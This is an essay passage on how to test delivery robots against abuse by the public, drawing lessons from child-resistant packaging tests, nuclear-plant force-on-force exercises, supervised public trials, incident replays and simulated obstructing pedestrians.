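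For individually sealed pills, a child defeats the package by getting at more than eight of them, or at a smaller number that could seriously harm a 25-pound child. The robot test would also need an equally exact definition of failure, so a developer would have to decide in advance whether a robot fails when it stops for ten seconds, arrives late or falls over.

Robot developers should copy the second test used for packages, in which a panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 tries the package. At least 90% must open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. The equivalent for a delivery robot would be a test with people who have a legitimate reason to stop it, such as a wheelchair user in a narrow passage. Without it, a developer could pass the abuse test by building a robot that pushes past everyone.

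The closing warning to the children amounts to an admission that the test has taught them something unsafe. A robot version would teach them that it is fine to join a friend in attacking a robot, and they might later try it on a heavier one in a mall. Developers could reduce this risk by asking children to stop the robot but never to break it, and by using a slow, padded robot with an adult ready to cut its motors.

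If children endanger themselves or others in the packaging test, the adult stops it and drops the pair from the results. A robot test must also stop in that case, but it should keep the pair's results, because dropping them would leave out the most severe abuse, which the developer most needs to know about.

Adult volunteers raise fewer of these problems, but some of the relevant adults are hard to recruit. A drunk person outside a bar at midnight can't give meaningful consent, and testing the same person sober the next afternoon wouldn't show how they treat a robot when drunk.

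### Professional attackers

Nuclear power plants can't recruit real terrorists to test their security, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on them since 1991. It calls these force-on-force exercises.

The attackers imitate a defined enemy, the "design basis threat". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes well-trained, dedicated people who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider, and may attack through several entry points at once. The number of attackers and other details are secret. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires exercises at least every three years that simulate this threat as closely as practicable.

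According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, inspectors look for weaknesses in a nuclear plant's security plans and past inspections, then design attacks to exploit them. The mock attackers try to reach vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them, with lasers in place of bullets. A second set of guards protects the plant from real attacks.

Such attackers can expose many weaknesses. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers from reaching their goal, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) puts the current failure rate at about 5% to 10% a year and accepts that security has improved significantly.

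The exercises reproduce attackers' persistence better than most robot tests, because the attackers continue until they win or the guards stop them. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that an exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with good outer defenses might never have to use its inner ones. Nuclear industry representatives suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer. A robot test has the same weakness if the tester stops after the robot survives one kick.

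No exercise can reproduce a willingness to die, but mock attackers who want to win can still do much of what a terrorist would do. Their incentives matter more than their sincerity, and in 2004 GAO worried about those incentives. The NRC had let the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the plants' owners, choose the company that would supply the attackers. Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress that this company already supplied the guards at about half the sites due for testing. An NRC inquiry identified the company as Wackenhut.

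The company's attackers would therefore often be trying to defeat their own colleagues, and a convincing victory could embarrass a customer. Investigators also thought the company's guards at a government nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, might have cheated in a similar exercise in 2003. The guards allegedly studied the attack plans in advance and disabled the sensors that recorded when a guard had been shot. These were reasons to doubt a good score, though they don't prove that the company's attackers would have held back. Congress has since required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, and the NRC says it keeps the attackers' work clearly separate from the guards'.

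The plants' owners may also have influenced how the threat was defined. GAO found that NRC staff had dropped certain weapons from a draft definition after the industry objected, in some cases because defending against them would cost too much. NRC officials said they had made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence. If robot companies helped write the list of permitted attacks, they would be similarly tempted to leave out any that no affordable robot would survive, such as throwing it into a canal.

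There is again a dispute over who should run the exercises. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to let plants conduct their own exercises, with the NRC observing. Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records the decision and tells staff to look for unintended consequences of no longer providing the mock attackers. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that plants "know their facilities better than we do", so their input will make the scenarios more realistic. Lyman objects that plants have too many opportunities to tilt their own tests in the guards' favor.

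Groom is right that insiders know where a robot's weaknesses are, but insiders also have to want to expose them. In Yakefu and colleagues' robot tests, the policies' creators used their knowledge to put objects where the robot would succeed. A robot company could share its knowledge with an independent team and let that team choose the attacks.

Such a team would need its own defined threat. The threat might be up to four adults who have ten minutes and whatever people normally carry, and who have watched videos of the robot but have no inside information. Companies could draw much of this definition from their records, whereas the NRC has to infer its threat from terrorism elsewhere.

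The team should be good at producing severe, coordinated acts, but it would probably still not reproduce a guest hanging a coat over the camera. The tests would also be expensive, because each session would occupy several skilled people and might wreck a robot. Fixing the problems afterward can cost more than the test. One nuclear plant reported spending $37 million on security in the six months after a poor result.

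Professional attackers can agree to the risk of injury, wear padding and rehearse how to stop, but safety precautions can give the test away. GAO saw a plant employee make gestures during a safety check that might have revealed the evening's targets to the guards. Plants also had 8 to 12 weeks' notice, and the mock attacks usually began soon after the agreed start time. Advance notice could also spoil a robot test, because engineers who know what the testers will do next month can retune the robot to handle it. The plan should therefore go to the people responsible for safety but not to the engineers.

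### Supervised trials in public

A trial in a public place can reproduce the motives, persistence and range of behavior found in public robot abuse all at once, because its participants are members of the public. The main drawbacks are that it takes time and needs supervision to keep people safe. The supervision can also change how they behave.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes running the trash barrel robots for 20 hours at Astor Place and a plaza in Brooklyn. A barrel's motors ran only while its hidden operator held down a button on the controller, so the robot would stop if the operator dropped the controller or ran to help someone.

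Early tests showed that if a barrel went out of radio range just before its operator sent a stop command, the motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. The team added a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that cuts power to the motors if no signal arrives for one second. A robot moving at walking pace can still travel more than a meter in that second.

A robotic trash barrel stays where it is when its motors are cut, but a humanoid may collapse onto the person who pushed it. A stop button on the robot's body would let a trapped person save themselves, but other people would press it for fun, as they did with Nao's power button.

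The team avoided posters because they might have driven some people away and attracted others who came only for the robots. When people consented after an encounter, the team recorded their spoken agreement instead of using a signed form, which would have been the only record connecting a person to the research. A leak of such records was the main risk. The team didn't ask for consent from people who only walked past.

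This procedure would work badly for abuse. Someone who has just broken a robot may refuse consent or leave before a researcher can ask for it. If the developer then has to delete the recording, the worst acts disappear from the data. If the person agrees, the recording contains both their consent and evidence that could help convict them. A company should promise not to press charges before it asks for consent, though it can't make that promise for the police. It could also ask an ethics board in advance whether it may keep measurements such as the force and time of a kick without the video.

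Bu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the operators was arguably a form of deception. Bystanders occasionally talked to the operators about the robots, and the operators couldn't pretend not to know who owned the robots. After consulting the university's ethics office, the team decided that operators would say the robots were part of a university study and offer to answer other questions later.

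It would be harder to justify leaving a robot alone outside a bar at midnight while hidden staff wait for someone to attack it. This might be the most realistic test available, but the company would be tempting people to commit what the Philadelphia police say can be a crime, and they could get hurt. A company that already delivers at midnight can learn much of the same by recording its ordinary deliveries.

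Liang and colleagues favor more openness. In their checklist, they advise researchers to inform the public about the deployment, place data protection signs where people will see them, and give people a way to have their data removed. A developer can follow much of this advice without spoiling the trial. For example, a sign can disclose that the robot is recording and who operates it without mentioning that the company is looking for abuse.

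A visible minder makes a test less realistic and should reduce abuse. People can see that the robot belongs to somebody, that there is a witness, and that the minder may call for help or the police. Someone who objects to the robot can also complain to the minder instead of blocking it. Less abuse around a minder would fit the Osaka mall, where children mostly abused the robot when no adult was nearby. Bu and colleagues kept their interviewers away from the robots until each encounter was over and still worried that people would connect the two, but they didn't measure the effect. A developer could measure it by running the same robot on the same route, on some days with a minder in a company vest and on others without one, while a second person watches from a distance every day.

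Moving the staff out of sight also makes them slower to help. Liang and colleagues recommend deciding who will be on site to handle the robot and what they should do when it fails. They also warn that staff should be ready for violence from bystanders and should consider whether their clothes make them look approachable or help them blend in.

Where a trial is held affects which kinds of persistence it can capture. Bu and colleagues recommend a tourist plaza for testing a robot on a varied crowd, and a neighborhood plaza for seeing how people adapt, because the same people keep returning. Researchers need a neighborhood plaza to find someone like Carolyn Marvin, who comes back for months. Publicity can also change the crowd. Passersby recognized the barrels from a trial a year earlier in another part of the city, so the team saved press coverage for the last day.

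These trials are slow because some kinds of abuse are rare. In the ten hours at Astor Place, one man pulled a barrel over. If that is the usual rate, a developer would need about 100 hours to see ten such acts. The barrels also ran on weekday afternoons, when people may be less likely to topple them than at night.

### Turning incidents into tests

Companies with thousands of robots already have far more than 100 hours of encounters with the public every day. They can turn each recorded act of abuse into a test and repeat it whenever they change the robot.

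Suppose somebody kicks a 68-kilogram delivery robot (about 150 pounds), and its motion sensors record a sudden sideways change in speed of 0.5 meters per second. The push it received, which engineers call the impulse, was at least

68 kg × 0.5 m/s = 34 newton-seconds.

The kick was probably harder than recorded, because the wheels' grip on the ground absorbs some of it. An engineer can reproduce the recorded part with a padded 20-kilogram weight on a rope. If the weight stops dead when it hits, it has to be moving at 34 / 20 = 1.7 meters per second, which takes a drop of about 15 centimeters. The engineer can then vary the force, height and direction of the blow, since the next person won't kick in the same place.

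The test should also reproduce what happened next. If the log shows a second kick three seconds later, the weight should swing again after three seconds, before the robot has settled. Once the log covers enough acts, the company can use their frequencies as the public's shares in the reweighting formula, as long as it allows for minor obstruction, which robots often fail to record.

Replays are seriously limited because the person in the log was reacting to the old robot. If the new software makes the robot turn left after the first kick, the recorded attacker will keep kicking where it used to be. Replays also include only abuse that somebody has already committed.

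None of the delivery companies appears to have published test cases drawn from its incident log. Serve says its robots can handle being kicked over, but outsiders can't tell whether the company bases any tests on kicks its robots have received on the sidewalk. Publishing the forces and timings of such incidents, without video, would help other developers and reveal little about the people involved.

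### Simulated people who interfere

Simulated people can react to both the old robot and the new one, but the simulated pedestrians that developers use to train robots are often far too polite. Those in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) yield, slow down and avoid collisions. They can't see the robot during training, so it has to do all the work of avoiding them, but they can see it during testing. Neither stage includes people who try to stop the robot.

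Adding random movement to simulated pedestrians doesn't reproduce deliberate obstruction. A child blocking a robot follows it when it turns, but random noise is as likely to move a pedestrian away from the robot as toward it. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024), researchers added increasing amounts of noise to simulated pedestrians over hundreds of trials. They acknowledge that real people don't deviate in this way, and ran a second set of experiments with more realistic and varied walkers.

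It is easy to build a crude simulation of a person blocking a robot. In many pedestrian models, one force pulls each person toward a destination and others push them away from obstacles. If the programmer sets the destination to the spot just ahead of the robot and removes the force that keeps people away from robots, the simulated person will keep stepping into the robot's path. It is harder to model when that person gets bored, whether a friend joins in and what they do if the robot tells them to stop.

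Researchers in an Osaka mall observed real children abusing a robot and built a model of that abuse. They combined the model with a pedestrian simulator to make the escape system that IEEE Spectrum describes. The system's success in the mall is good evidence that the model captured something true about those children.

A developer could use the same parts to simulate thousands of encounters and select those in which the model predicts abuse. The simulated children would then block, cover or push the robot for as long as real children did. They could leave if the robot moved toward adults, so the test would show whether the robot's behavior shortened the encounter.

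The simulation restores persistence if the durations come from observation, but it reproduces motive only as a rule for when to continue. It can't restore repertoire, because a simulated child will never find the power button unless a programmer has included one and programmed the child to look for it. The simulated children would also be based on children in one Osaka mall with one kind of robot, so a company would need new observations before using them to predict behavior on a Philadelphia sidewalk at night.

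A simulation can't injure anyone, but building one depends on recordings of people, many of them children, who never agreed to help. A model of blocking and kicking needs positions, heights, times and forces but not faces, so a company can delete the faces once it has extracted the measurements.
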